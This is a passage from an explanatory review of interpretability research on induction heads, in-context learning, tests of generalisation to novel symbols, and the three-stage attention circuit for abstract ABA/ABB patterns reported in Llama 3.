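Some heads that pass the test on random tokens can also translate, although copying one token at a time is awkward when many words consist of several tokens and translations rarely divide in the same places. Olsson and colleagues found one in a model with 13 billion parameters. Given a sentence in English, French and German, it attended to the word in an earlier version that corresponded to the next word in the current one, even though the word order differed. It scored 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying, perhaps because later layers still had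 to process its output.

Another head in the same model matched lines by category. The text consisted of lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. At each colon the head put about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines with the same combination of categories, and it often ignored lines that shared a word but had a different combination.

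Olsson and colleagues describe such heads as completing A\* B\* … A with B, where A\* and B\* resemble A and B in some learned space. This makes the heads more useful. It also makes them less like a variable lookup, because matching by similarity depends on what the model has learned about particular tokens, such as months or fruit, and so doesn't treat all tokens alike as an exact match would.

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that models also have separate heads for copying whole words. Their example is "waxwing", a bird whose name one tokeniser splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They put random tokens before the word, then repeated the random tokens followed by "w", so that the model should continue with "ax". In a second prompt they changed the first half, which left the model nothing to copy from. They then patched one head's output from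 the intact prompt into the altered one, at the position just before "w". A head that carries only the next token should have little effect on what comes after "w". If the patch makes "ax" more likely, the head has probably moved the whole word. Over 1,024 names and phrases,

concept-copying score = average of [P(second token with patch) − P(second token without patch)]

The corresponding token-copying score replaces the word with random tokens and measures the probability of the next token. In the four models tested, all with 6 to 8 billion parameters, the two scores largely picked out different heads. Token heads tended to attend to the next token, and concept heads to the last token of the next word, where models tend to store the word's meaning. Some heads did both.

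Ablation revealed a double dissociation between token heads and concept heads. The models saw a list of ten words and had to produce a second list from it. After the top token heads were removed, Llama 2 could no longer copy lists of random tokens, but it could still translate and give synonyms and antonyms. Removing the concept heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms, but not the copying of random tokens. Llama 2 could still copy ordinary English words after either ablation. The result was less clear in Pythia, and the separation was weaker for words that fit in a single token.

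With 32 token heads removed, Llama 2 paraphrased sentences it should have copied. It changed "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines" to "I have reread my comments on his lines". Llama 3 rewrote a Python loop as a shorter expression with the same meaning. Feucht and colleagues compare this to deep dyslexia, in which a patient may read "canary" as "parrot".

Each route has only some of the properties of a symbol. Token heads can copy arbitrary content, but they work on fragments of words. Concept heads copy a whole word as a unit, in a form that may be the same across languages, but they can't reproduce a meaningless string.

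### How much in-context learning depends on induction heads

In-context learning is a model's ability to use the preceding text to improve its predictions without changing its weights. Olsson and colleagues measured it by how much lower the model's loss (its prediction error) is at the 500th token than at the 50th. They proposed that induction heads, including those that match approximately, are responsible for most in-context learning in transformers of any size.

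Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models and carried out more than 50,000 ablations of individual heads. In small models without MLP layers, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. The logits of such a model are close to a sum of contributions from its heads, so ablating a head measures its effect fairly directly. In small models with MLP layers, removing induction heads also reduced in-context learning, but part of the effect could have come from disturbing the MLPs. They did no ablations on large models. Their evidence for those models was correlational, mainly that induction heads appeared abruptly in training just as in-context learning improved, and they called it preliminary.

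Removing most other heads made in-context learning appear to increase. Losing them damages ordinary prediction, which leaves more for copying to contribute later in the text. The gap between the two positions that the measure compares therefore grows, even though the model as a whole gets worse.

Later ablations support a large role for induction heads in tasks that involve repetition. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tests models on artificial token sequences that they have to learn from context. It reports that removing all induction heads reduced performance to chance in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads did little harm.

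Doan and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B ten labelled examples and asked it to classify a new string, for instance by whether its letters repeat, as in XHXH. Removing one induction head had little effect, but removing three or more reduced the share of patterned strings that the model labelled correctly by about 75 per cent. On these letter tasks, removing three heads also improved its accuracy on strings without a pattern, so some of the fall may reflect a general shift towards the "no pattern" label. Silencing up to 250 MLP neurons in the last layers lowered performance on patterned strings by as much as 60 per cent, so the model relied on these neurons as well as the induction heads.

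Most interest in in-context learning concerns few-shot tasks, in which the model has to infer the task from several examples in the prompt, such as English words with their French translations. Induction heads are one possible explanation for this ability, and function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task itself, are another. Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared the two in 12 language models in 2025 and found that few-shot performance depended mainly on function-vector heads, especially in larger models. This is compatible with much of what Olsson and colleagues found, because copying names and phrases can account for much of the fall in loss over a long text even if it doesn't explain how a model works out that it should translate.

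High induction scores also do not reliably show how much a model depends on its induction heads. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) trained models of 0.13 to 1 billion parameters with short repeated random sequences mixed into the text. The added sequences reliably increased induction-head activity but did not consistently improve few-shot results. At the largest size, the best variant averaged 24.3 on standard benchmarks, against 24.2 for a model trained on natural text alone. The natural-text model was better on simple tasks such as capitalising a word. Removing the top 2 per cent of induction heads in each layer also caused the largest relative drop in the natural-text models. The added sequences seem to have produced more induction heads that the models could do without.

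In Saldaña Ulloa's experiments, removing the single best induction head clearly reduced in-context copying in three models from the OPT and Pythia families. In the GPT-2 family the effect was weak or statistically insignificant, despite high scores. Removing the whole MLP block in the same layer did at least as much damage as removing the head. In the smaller Pythia-70m, the drop was 2.16 for the MLP and 1.41 for the head. This rules out the idea that one head does the copying by itself. It doesn't show that the MLP copies anything, because the block is a much larger part of the model than one head, and later layers may fail without its normal output. The weak effects in GPT-2 could mean that other induction heads took over.

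Godey and Artzi approached the question from the other direction, by building copying into the architecture. Their models have an extra output module that chooses an earlier position and copies the token there. The final prediction mixes this module's probabilities with the usual ones:

p(next token) = (1 − λ)·p(usual) + λ·p(copied)

The model recomputes λ at each step. On repeated random sequences totaling 128 tokens, 1.7-billion-parameter models with the copy module had 4 induction heads, while ordinary models of the same size had 13 to 15. When all or some layers could attend to the full text, the models with the module also copied almost perfectly at every length tested. The ordinary full-attention model got worse as the distance grew. At a total length of 2,048 tokens, its average loss was 13.8, or a typical probability of about one in a million for the correct token. Uniform guessing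 would have given a loss of 10.8, or about one in 49,000.

The number of induction heads therefore doesn't measure how well a model copies. Much like an induction head, the copy module uses queries and keys to choose a position, but it doesn't have to pass the result through the usual output step. When Godey and Artzi prevented the module from sending a training signal to the rest of the model, most of its benefit disappeared. The module also gave no improvement in models that predict single bytes, whose vocabulary has only 257 symbols. Apparently, attention can support copying well enough, and much of the difficulty is in learning to copy with a large vocabulary.

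## Testing for operations over variables with novel symbols

Suppose someone reads "wug dax wug" and "fep lom fep" and then has to finish "zib tor". If they answer "zib", they have presumably applied an operation that works for any word: repeat the first item in third place. Tests with novel symbols use arbitrary symbols so that associations learned for particular items can't help, which makes success evidence of an operation over variables. Random sequences are used to find induction heads for the same reason, but an induction head can't complete a pattern like this one.

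### Marcus's criterion and the infant experiment

Marcus is concerned with what he calls universally quantified one-to-one mappings, which hold for every instance of a variable and give each input its own output. In *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind*, Chuma, Otsuka and Sato (2026) give the example of a made-up verb, "blicket". English speakers who have never heard it will still form the past tense "blicketed". Chuma et al. think Marcus's objection applies unchanged to today's networks, because adding parameters can't give an architecture an operation it lacks. But training might supply the operation, and tests with new symbols can provide evidence of that.

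In 1999 Marcus and three colleagues tried such a test on seven-month-old infants. For about two minutes, each infant listened to 16 three-word sentences, played three times each, that all followed one pattern, either ABA ("ga ti ga") or ABB ("ga ti ti"). The infant then heard sentences made entirely of new words, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", from a speaker behind a flashing light. Fifteen of the 16 infants looked at the light longer when the sentence broke the pattern they had heard before. The average looking time was 9.0 seconds for sentences that broke the pattern and 6.3 seconds for those that followed it.

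The infants might have learned a sequence of sound types instead, such as voiced, unvoiced, voiced. A second experiment used words that ruled this out, and again 15 of 16 infants looked longer at the unfamiliar pattern. A third compared AAB with ABB, since an infant could tell ABA from ABB just by noticing an immediate repetition. All 16 infants distinguished the two patterns. Marcus and colleagues concluded that infants learn rules about placeholders, such as "the first item is the same as the third". They also tested the simple recurrent network, a popular model that reads a sequence one item at a time. It failed because it adjusts the connections for each word independently.

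The infants' looking times show that they could tell two patterns apart. Marcus's criterion requires more, because a one-to-one mapping has to produce the particular word that completes the pattern.

### Networks that pass

Psychologists McClelland and Plaut replied that the infants could have used statistical information rather than rules. Mark Seidenberg and Jeffrey Elman trained a network to sort the sequences by pattern, with feedback on each answer, and the network generalised to new sequences. Marcus objected that the feedback contained the rule. Whoever supplies the feedback must apply something like "for all syllables x and y, output 1 if x = y and 0 otherwise", so the whole system includes a rule even if the network doesn't. Seidenberg and Elman (1999), in *Networks are not 'hidden rules'*, answered that feedback determines the task but not how the network performs it. The network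 could use degrees of similarity between stimuli, which wouldn't affect a rule's output.

The argument continued for years. In *Generalization In Simple Recurrent Networks*, Vilcu and Hadley disputed Elman's claim that simple recurrent networks generalise as the infants did. *Neural networks discover a near-identity relation to distinguish simple syntactic forms* (2006) defends a different model, which told the patterns apart by detecting when two words in a sentence were nearly identical. That relation applies to new words, but it is a matter of degree.

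Much of the disagreement came from how researchers had coded the words. In *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020) agree with Marcus that a network can't generalise to new words if each word has its own input unit. Marcus's perceptron failed for a similar reason on the digit that was always 0 in training. Geiger and colleagues instead gave each item a vector of random numbers, so every input unit is active for every item.

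A small network can then compare any two items. Let the items be a = (a₁, a₂) and b = (b₁, b₂). Four hidden units compute a₁ − b₁, a₂ − b₂, b₁ − a₁ and b₂ − a₂, and replace negative results with zero. Their sum is

|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂|

which is zero only if the items are identical. This works for any values of a and b. Networks that learned the comparison from examples became almost perfect on new vectors, though they needed upwards of 1,000 examples.

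For the ABA pattern, Geiger and colleagues trained a recurrent network only on correct sequences, without labels for right and wrong answers. It learned to continue the pattern from items it had never seen. This took tens of thousands of training examples, including repeats, whereas the infants heard 48 sentences. The researchers also helped the network by matching its output vector to the nearest item in a list that included the new items, and counting that item as its answer.

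These experiments are strong evidence that networks can learn equality without built-in symbolic operators, but they don't explain how infants learn so quickly. Geiger and colleagues accept that an advocate of symbols could describe their networks as having learned symbols.

### Transformers and unseen symbols

Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, turned this kind of test into a family of tasks about which they could prove theorems. A template is a string with wildcards, written here as α and β. One task has two templates:

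α = 1; β = −1; print(α) → +1

α = 1; β = −1; print(β) → −1

The training examples replace the wildcards with variable names, and the test examples use names that never appeared in training. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that a wide enough one-layer transformer can learn any task of this kind, as long as no string fits two templates. With n training examples, the error on unseen names is at most

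C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ)

Here C is a constant that depends on the task, and for large n the bound holds with probability close to 1 − δ. ρ measures the diversity of the data and equals 1 divided by the probability that the most common name appears in an example. If there are 1,000 equally likely names and each program uses two, each name appears in one program in 500, so ρ is 500. More examples with the same few names would reduce the first term but not the second.

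Attention makes this possible because it compares the tokens within a string. Consider the templates αα and αβ. The two symbols match in AA but not in AB. CC has the same pattern of matches as AA, even if C is new. An ordinary perceptron effectively compares a new string with the training strings position by position. CC shares no symbols with AA or AB, so this comparison gives no basis for grouping it with one rather than the other. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that perceptrons fail on unseen symbols regardless of the amount of training data. This result is compatible with the success of Geiger and colleagues' networks, because the proof represents each symbol with its own input entry rather than a random vector.

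The theorem about transformers assumes an extremely wide model in which training changes only the last layer. It shows that the architecture can support this kind of generalisation, but a real language model may not have achieved it.

Producing a new symbol is harder than classifying a string that contains one. The simplest task that requires producing one is copying a symbol α. Boix-Adserà and colleagues analysed a model with only an attention layer and proved that, as the embedding dimension grows, early training stops improving the model's copying of unseen symbols. An attention head copies a token by multiplying its embedding by a matrix. Early training improves this matrix only along the directions of embeddings in the training data, and in a space with many dimensions a new embedding is almost perpendicular to all of them.

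To fix this, Boix-Adserà and colleagues added the identity matrix, which passes on any vector unchanged, scaled by one trainable number per head. A similar term in the query–key product makes matching tokens easier to detect, and it reduced the data needed for several template tasks by about a factor of ten. Ordinary training can produce something similar. Some heads in the released version of GPT-2 have matrices with unusually strong diagonals, so they resemble the identity matrix. The released model also did better than a randomly initialised copy when fine-tuned to tell ABA from ABB.

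### Scrambled alphabets

Almost every token given to a large language model has already appeared in its training data, so researchers have tested models with familiar letters in an unfamiliar order instead of new symbols. In a letter-string analogy, "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", and the task is to change "i j k l" in the same way, to "i j k m". Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 did at least as well as people on several kinds of analogy, including this one. But the alphabet appears often in training data, so GPT-3 might have relied on memorised sequences.

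Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, gave people and GPT-3 a made-up alphabet that began "x y l k w", so advancing the last letter of "x y l" gives "x y k". They also used steps of two letters instead of one, and GPT-3 did worse on these problems. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, moved between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with other symbols. People remained accurate, while GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got much worse. Lewis and Mitchell also checked that the models understood the new alphabets by asking which letter came after or before a given one, and the models were usually right.

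In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) blamed the failures on difficulty with counting. Working with an unfamiliar alphabet requires keeping track of positions in a list, which language models did badly. GPT-4 performed about as well as people when it could run code to count, and significantly worse when it couldn't.

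Lewis and Mitchell's check doesn't rule out this explanation. The alphabet is in the prompt, so an induction head could find the next letter. Taking two steps for several letters in a row is harder. But the experiment with code moves some of the work outside the network, since finding the item at a given position in a list is itself a kind of dereferencing. GPT-4 may well have understood the analogies, but its success with code is not evidence that the transformer could carry out the operation by itself.

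The early scores are now mainly of historical interest. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five more recent models 1,200 problems each in one scrambled alphabet. The problems covered six tasks, such as extending a sequence, sorting it or correcting a wrong letter.

| Model | Correct, one-letter steps (%) | Correct, two-letter steps (%) |
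|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.17 | 97.33 |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.50 | 85.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.67 | 76.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.33 | 62.67 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.67 | 29.50 |

On two-letter steps, every model except GLM-5.3 beat the 51.5 per cent that people had scored in an earlier study. But some models still did very poorly at particular skills. Qwen3.8-27B corrected a wrong letter in only 3 per cent of two-letter problems, and GLM-5.3 in 7 per cent.

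GPT-5.4's results are strong evidence that language models can solve these problems in an unfamiliar alphabet. They provide less evidence about what happens in a single pass through the network, because a model that writes out its reasoning can look up one letter at a time and read its earlier results from the text. At low reasoning effort, its score on one-letter steps was about 10 points lower, at 89.33 per cent.

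### Algebra with letters that change meaning

Letters in a scrambled alphabet still have associations from ordinary text. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, trained small transformers from scratch on a task in which no letter ever had a stable meaning. Each sequence consists of facts about finite groups, written with 16 letters. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into another element, subject to certain laws. A clock with three hours, 0, 1 and 2, is an example, with 1 + 2 = 0. If k stands for 0, f for 1 and b for 2, the model might see

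fk = f, fb = k, kb = b

and have to complete "ff =" with b. In the next sequence f might stand for 0, or belong to a different group. A sequence can have 200 facts and mix several groups, each with its own letters.

Todd and colleagues trained their main model, which had four layers with eight heads each, on groups that describe addition on clocks with 3 to 10 hours and the symmetries of the triangle, square and pentagon. To rule out copying, they tested it on sequences in which neither the final fact nor its reverse had appeared earlier (for "xy =", the reverse is "yx ="), and it was 99.4 per cent accurate. It was also almost perfect on eight-element groups it had not been trained on. It generally did better when the sequence contained more facts, and larger groups required more of them.

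Several methods can lead to the same answer, so Todd and colleagues built separate sets of problems that particular methods could solve. The model's accuracy on each, in per cent, was:

| Method that gives the answer | 5 facts | 50 facts | 200 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the same fact | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Copying the reversed fact | 92 | 98 | 99 |
| Using the identity element | 94 | 99 | 98 |
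| Eliminating other answers | 57 | 97 | 76 |
| Chaining facts (associativity) | 65 | 60.2 | 40 |

They then used patching to find out how the model carried out the first four. One head in the last layer does most of the copying. When they patched its output from a sequence with a copyable answer into a sequence without one, the probability of that answer rose by 0.91 on average. No other head had an effect above 0.08. When only the reversed fact was available, the same head had an effect of 0.48. The head also copies wrong answers. In the symmetry groups, where xy and yx can differ, the token it favoured was correct just 32.5 per cent of the time when it had only a reversed fact to copy.

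The identity element leaves every other element unchanged, as k does in the example. Given "kb =", one head raises the logits of both k and b. The copying head then attends to earlier facts showing that k is the identity and lowers k's logit, which leaves b with the higher logit. Todd and colleagues triggered the first step on other problems by shifting the last layer's attention output in one direction, which made the two letters' logits nearly equal. When they also inserted a false fact that made one letter look like the identity, that letter's logit fell.

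Elimination finds the answer by ruling out candidates. For "ff =", the candidates are the letters known to belong to the group, which are k, f and b. In any group, combining f with two different elements gives two different results. Since fk = f and fb = k, ff can't be f or k, so it must be b. Todd and colleagues trained one 16-dimensional subspace to capture the set of candidates and another subspace to capture the eliminated answers. Swapping the candidate subspace between sequences gave the predicted answer 99.8 per cent of the time.

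A trained subspace can create an artificial pathway, so this result alone would not be conclusive. Tests on quasigroups, which the model had not trained on, provide separate support. Quasigroups allow elimination but need not be associative. When the model couldn't copy, its overall accuracy never exceeded about 50 per cent, but it reached 100 per cent on problems where elimination left one answer.

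This account of how the model solves the problems is incomplete. Averaged over sequence lengths, the model solved 87.3 per cent of the problems that ruled out copying. The identity rule could solve 28.7 per cent and elimination another 39.1 per cent, so at least 19.5 percentage points must have come from something else. Chaining facts could account for another 16.9 points, but the model does this unreliably. Some correct answers may be lucky guesses among the last few candidates.

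Transformers often solve arithmetic differently when each token always stands for the same number. In earlier studies, small models trained on clock arithmetic learned embeddings that vary periodically, like points around a circle. On a clock with p hours, the number n corresponds to the angle 2πn/p. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, which a network can do with identities such as

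cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

Pretrained language models have similar periodic structure in their number embeddings. This solution works only if each token's embedding contains its value. Todd and colleagues' task made that impossible, and their models learned to use relations between the facts instead.

This result counts against Chuma and colleagues' view that training can't produce operations over variables. But the models tested had no alternative to a more abstract method. A language model may often be able to rely on its embeddings instead, because words in ordinary text have fairly stable meanings.

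### What passing leaves open

The symbols in most of these tests are new only in a limited sense. Todd and colleagues' models saw all 16 letters constantly during training, and only the assignments were new. The letters in a scrambled alphabet probably have some of the best-trained embeddings in a language model, and even an invented word usually consists of familiar tokens. A model could therefore pass all these tests and still fail on a token it had hardly ever seen, where Boix-Adserà and colleagues' theorem predicts trouble with copying. Marcus's criterion covers every instance, including such rarely seen tokens.

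A correct answer also doesn't show which mechanism produced it. A network could recognise "wo fe wo" by subtracting vectors, detecting near-identity or representing the abstract pattern. Griffiths and colleagues argue that networks and people now show comparable compositionality when judged by the same empirical standards, so further comparison will require new methods. One option is to examine the internals of a model that passes, as researchers have done with the attention heads that complete ABA and ABB patterns in Llama 3.

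## The three-stage circuit for abstract rules in Llama 3

After reading "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest", Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, usually completes "ks ixe" with "ks". The third group shares no tokens with the first two, so the model must have picked up something more abstract than the tokens. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to find out what it was. Their prompts looked like this:

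iac ^ ilege ^ iac

ptest ^ yi ^ ptest

ks ^ ixe ^

The pattern here is ABA. Other prompts used ABB, for which the answer would be "ixe". The researchers drew the tokens at random from the model's vocabulary, and no two examples in a prompt shared a token. The model answered 95 per cent of 2,000 such prompts correctly.

An ordinary induction head can't complete such a pattern. Yang and colleagues proposed that the model relies on three other kinds of attention head, which work in successive layers.

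### One prompt through the three stages

Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, act at the last token of each complete example. At the second "iac", a head's query matches the key at the first "iac", and the head adds the code for role A to the residual stream, which means roughly "same as the first item". The second "ptest" gets the same code, although the token is different. In an ABB example, the third item matches the second, so it gets the code for role B.

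Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, act at the final caret, where the model has to produce its answer. They attend to the third item of each example. Both items have role A, so the heads predict that role A comes next. The model has not yet predicted a token.

Retrieval heads in the later layers find the token that has the predicted role. Their queries encode that role, and their keys at "ks" and "ixe" encode the roles of those two tokens. The predicted role, A, matches the key at "ks", so the heads copy "ks". In programming terms, this dereferences the variable A. It only works if the model has already bound role A to "ks" and role B to "ixe". Yang and colleagues relied on earlier research for this binding step.

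### How a position becomes a role

A head can compare two tokens and then output something that doesn't depend on them, even though value vectors usually carry information about tokens.

Suppose that at the third item of an example, a symbol abstraction head gives a weight of 0.9 to the earlier item that matches and 0.1 to the one that doesn't. If the value vector v(x) encodes the token x, the head's outputs for the two examples above are

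0.9 v(iac) + 0.1 v(ilege)

0.9 v(ptest) + 0.1 v(yi)

and nothing marks them as instances of one pattern. Now suppose the value vectors encode only an item's place in its example, with s₁ for first and s₂ for second. Both examples then give

0.9 s₁ + 0.1 s₂

while any ABB example gives 0.1 s₁ + 0.9 s₂. The tokens determine the weights, but they leave no other trace in the output.

Yang and colleagues took this idea from the Abstractor, a modified transformer that Altabaa, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Abstractors and relational cross-attention*, designed for learning relations. If wᵢⱼ is the attention from position i to position j, the two kinds of attention are

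ordinary attention: outputᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ v(xⱼ)

Abstractor: outputᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sⱼ

The vector sⱼ identifies an item without describing it. Altabaa and colleagues call these vectors symbols, and compare them to the x in y = x². In the simplest version, sⱼ encodes the item's position. In one experiment, they put 64 random vectors in an arbitrary order and trained networks to judge which of two vectors came first, using half of all possible pairs. The Abstractor learned to judge pairs it had not seen, while a multilayer perceptron could not learn the task.

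Unlike the Abstractor, Llama has no built-in constraint that enforces this separation. Its value vectors are computed from the same residual stream that carries the tokens' identities, so training would have had to produce value matrices that keep an item's place and discard the rest.

### Patching a role while the answer stays the same

To test the proposal, Yang and colleagues patched the outputs of heads from one prompt into another. They built the pairs of prompts so that either the roles or the tokens would differ, but not both. With the tokens above, the prompts would be:

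| Prompt | Text | Pattern | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest, ks ixe | ABA | ks |
| Role donor | ilege iac iac, yi ptest ptest, ixe ks | ABB | ks |
| Token donor | iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest, ixe ks | ABA | ixe |

The first example ends in "iac" in both the target and the role donor, but "iac" has role A in the target and role B in the donor. If a head encodes only the token, patching its output from the role donor should change nothing. If it encodes the role, the model should treat the target as an ABB prompt and answer "ixe". Neither original prompt has "ixe" as its right answer, so copying the donor's answer can't produce this result.

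The token donor has the same pattern as the target, with the last two tokens swapped. Patching from it should not affect heads that predict a role, but it should make heads that fetch the token produce "ixe".

The effects appeared where Yang and colleagues had predicted. Patches from the role donor worked in early layers at the third item of each example, and in middle layers at the final caret. Patches from the token donor worked in later layers at the final caret. Yang and colleagues call this a double dissociation between roles and tokens. When they patched heads one at a time, relatively few had an effect, and a head's score for one of the three functions was largely unrelated to its scores for the other two.

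The first version of the paper, a February 2025 preprint, averaged these scores over only 20 prompts. The extended conference version used 200 and added a significance test. For each head, the researchers randomly swapped the patched and unpatched results, repeated this 5,000 times, and set a threshold that even the best of the model's 5,120 heads would pass by chance less than 5 per cent of the time.

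### What the heads read and write

The attention patterns also fit the proposal. Symbol abstraction heads attended from the third item to the first in ABA examples and to the second in ABB examples. Symbolic induction heads attended from the final caret to the third items. Retrieval heads attended to "ks" or "ixe", depending on the pattern.

For the similarity analysis, Yang and colleagues arranged each set of tokens into four prompts, so that the same token appeared in both roles. They then checked whether a head's vectors were more alike when the roles matched or when the tokens matched. The correlations with these two hypotheses were:

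| Vectors compared | Roles | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction heads: values | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Symbol abstraction heads: outputs | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction heads: outputs | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval heads: queries | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| Retrieval heads: values | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The results are good evidence that the values of symbol abstraction heads encode place. The researchers measured these values at the first two items of each example, where role and place coincide because the first item always has role A and the second always has role B. The keys of the same heads need to encode the token for matching to work, but they fitted the role hypothesis (0.62) much better than the token hypothesis (0.22). A small amount of token information may be enough to find a match.

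Symbolic induction heads appear to rely more on an item's place in the example than on the role before it, which makes them less like ordinary induction heads than their name suggests. An ordinary induction head attends to a position based on what came before it, so a symbolic version might attend to positions that follow role B. But the third item follows role B in both ABA and ABB, so these patterns can't show whether a head uses the preceding role or the item's place. Yang and colleagues separated the two possibilities with longer patterns such as AABA and ABCB, in which different roles come before the third item. The heads' queries and keys matched place in the example (correlations of 0.63 and 0.73) better than the preceding role (0.33 and 0.29).

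The outputs of the symbol abstraction heads retain some information about the tokens, so they are not purely abstract. For this reason, Yang and colleagues wrote in the preprint that the model more likely implements an approximate version of their scheme. They later trained a linear probe on the outputs to tell ABA from ABB prompts, and tested it on prompts with entirely different tokens. It was more than 98 per cent accurate for both symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads. Part of each output therefore represents the pattern in a way that carries over to new tokens, but a probe can't show whether later heads use only that part.

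When the model answered incorrectly, the outputs of its symbolic induction heads fitted the role hypothesis less well, with a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.63 on correct trials. The drop was smaller for symbol abstraction heads, from 0.52 to 0.47.

### Removing the heads

Yang and colleagues also removed heads of each type cumulatively, starting with those with the highest patching scores. The probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead removed the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, or heads chosen at random, they had to remove almost all the heads in the model to get the same result.

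The researchers concluded that all three types of attention head are necessary and sufficient for the task. "Necessary" is reasonable for the top-scoring heads as a group, because the ablations used new prompts and had two sensible controls. But the ablations measured performance only on ABA and ABB prompts. Retrieval heads might be general copying heads, in which case removing them would damage any task that involves repeating a token from the prompt. Testing the ablations on an unrelated task would have helped to show how specialised the heads are.

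The claim that these heads are sufficient is harder to defend. Yang and colleagues mean that changing the heads' outputs changes the answer predictably, which is true, but the rest of the model was still running. A stronger test would disable the other heads and check whether the model could still do the task with only these three groups. It probably could not, because patching between ABA and ABB prompts detects only components that behave differently for the two patterns. Patching would miss a head that finds the boundaries between examples, which would be essential to the task.

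### Function vectors

Yang and colleagues checked whether symbolic induction heads were already known under another name. Across all the heads in the model, symbolic induction scores correlated only weakly with the prefix-matching scores used to identify ordinary induction heads (0.13 in the preprint and 0.11 in the extended version), so the two kinds of head are mostly different. Symbolic induction scores correlated much more strongly with scores for producing function vectors (0.82 in the preprint and 0.86 in the extended version).

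Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a small number of attention heads carry a compact representation of whatever task the examples in a prompt demonstrate, such as giving a word's opposite. A researcher can find these heads by shuffling the answers so that the examples no longer make sense, then replacing one head's output with its average output on intact prompts. A head scores highly if this restores much of the probability of the correct answer. The function vector is the sum of the top heads' average outputs. Adding it to the residual stream at the end of a prompt that has no examples can still make the model do the task.

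Function vectors also work in ordinary text that looks nothing like the original examples, and adding two of them produces a combined task to some extent. However, *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that they failed to trigger tasks this way in Google's Gemma 3 models.

Yang and colleagues infer from the high correlation between the two scores that symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads are essentially the same, and that function vectors can therefore carry out symbolic computation. But both scores came from patching the final position on the same ABA and ABB prompts. Any head that passes information about which pattern applies to the rest of the model should score well on both, so the correlation doesn't show whether that information is a symbol.

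When function-vector scores were computed at the third item of each example instead, they correlated with the scores for symbol abstraction heads (0.47) and hardly at all with those for symbolic induction heads (0.06). This suggests that the model starts representing the task within individual examples and combines the results at the end.

### A role or a rule?

Because the prompts use only two patterns and leave out one token, it is difficult to tell whether a head encodes a role or a whole rule. The third item of each example and the answer always have role A in ABA prompts and role B in ABB prompts. A head that encoded only the ABA rule would therefore pass the patching tests and the similarity analysis just as well as one that encoded role A. Even the extended paper describes the same probe as predicting the rule in one place and the variable in another.

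Whether the heads encode roles or whole rules matters for whether they use symbols. A role is a reusable part, so a model with a code for role A should also be able to use it in AAB or ABCA. A label for a whole rule is more like the node labelled "A and B" in Fodor and Pylyshyn's example, which affects other nodes but has no internal structure.

Patterns with two missing tokens could help show whether symbolic induction heads encode roles or the rule. After two complete examples of ABBA, the prompt might give only "ks ixe", leaving the model to supply role B and then role A. The role changes between these steps while the rule stays the same. If the heads encode roles, patching their outputs from the second step into the first should make the model produce "ks" too early, instead of "ixe". Yang and colleagues tried four-item patterns that would suit this experiment, but used them to study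 the heads' queries and keys.

Until someone runs such a test, the findings are better evidence for an abstract signal that controls copying than for a set of reusable roles. That is still a substantial result, because the signal depends little on which tokens are in the prompt and the later heads use it. But it does not resolve the dispute between symbolic and neural approaches, although Yang and colleagues think it does.

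### Other models and tasks

The extended paper covers 13 models from four families. All the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models were nearly perfect on the task after ten examples. They also all had significant numbers of each type of head, in the expected order. The GPT-2 models did poorly. They had some symbolic induction and retrieval heads, but few or no symbol abstraction heads.

Yang and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B on two other tasks. In letter-string analogies, the model either advanced the last letter of a group ("i j k" to "i j l") or moved the first letter back ("j k l" to "i k l"). In verbal analogies, it completed pairs of synonyms or antonyms. Patching again revealed three stages in the same order. The letter task required an extra step because the model had to change a letter, not just copy it. The MLP layers had most of their effect after the retrieval heads, so the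 model seems to retrieve the old letter first and then compute the new one.

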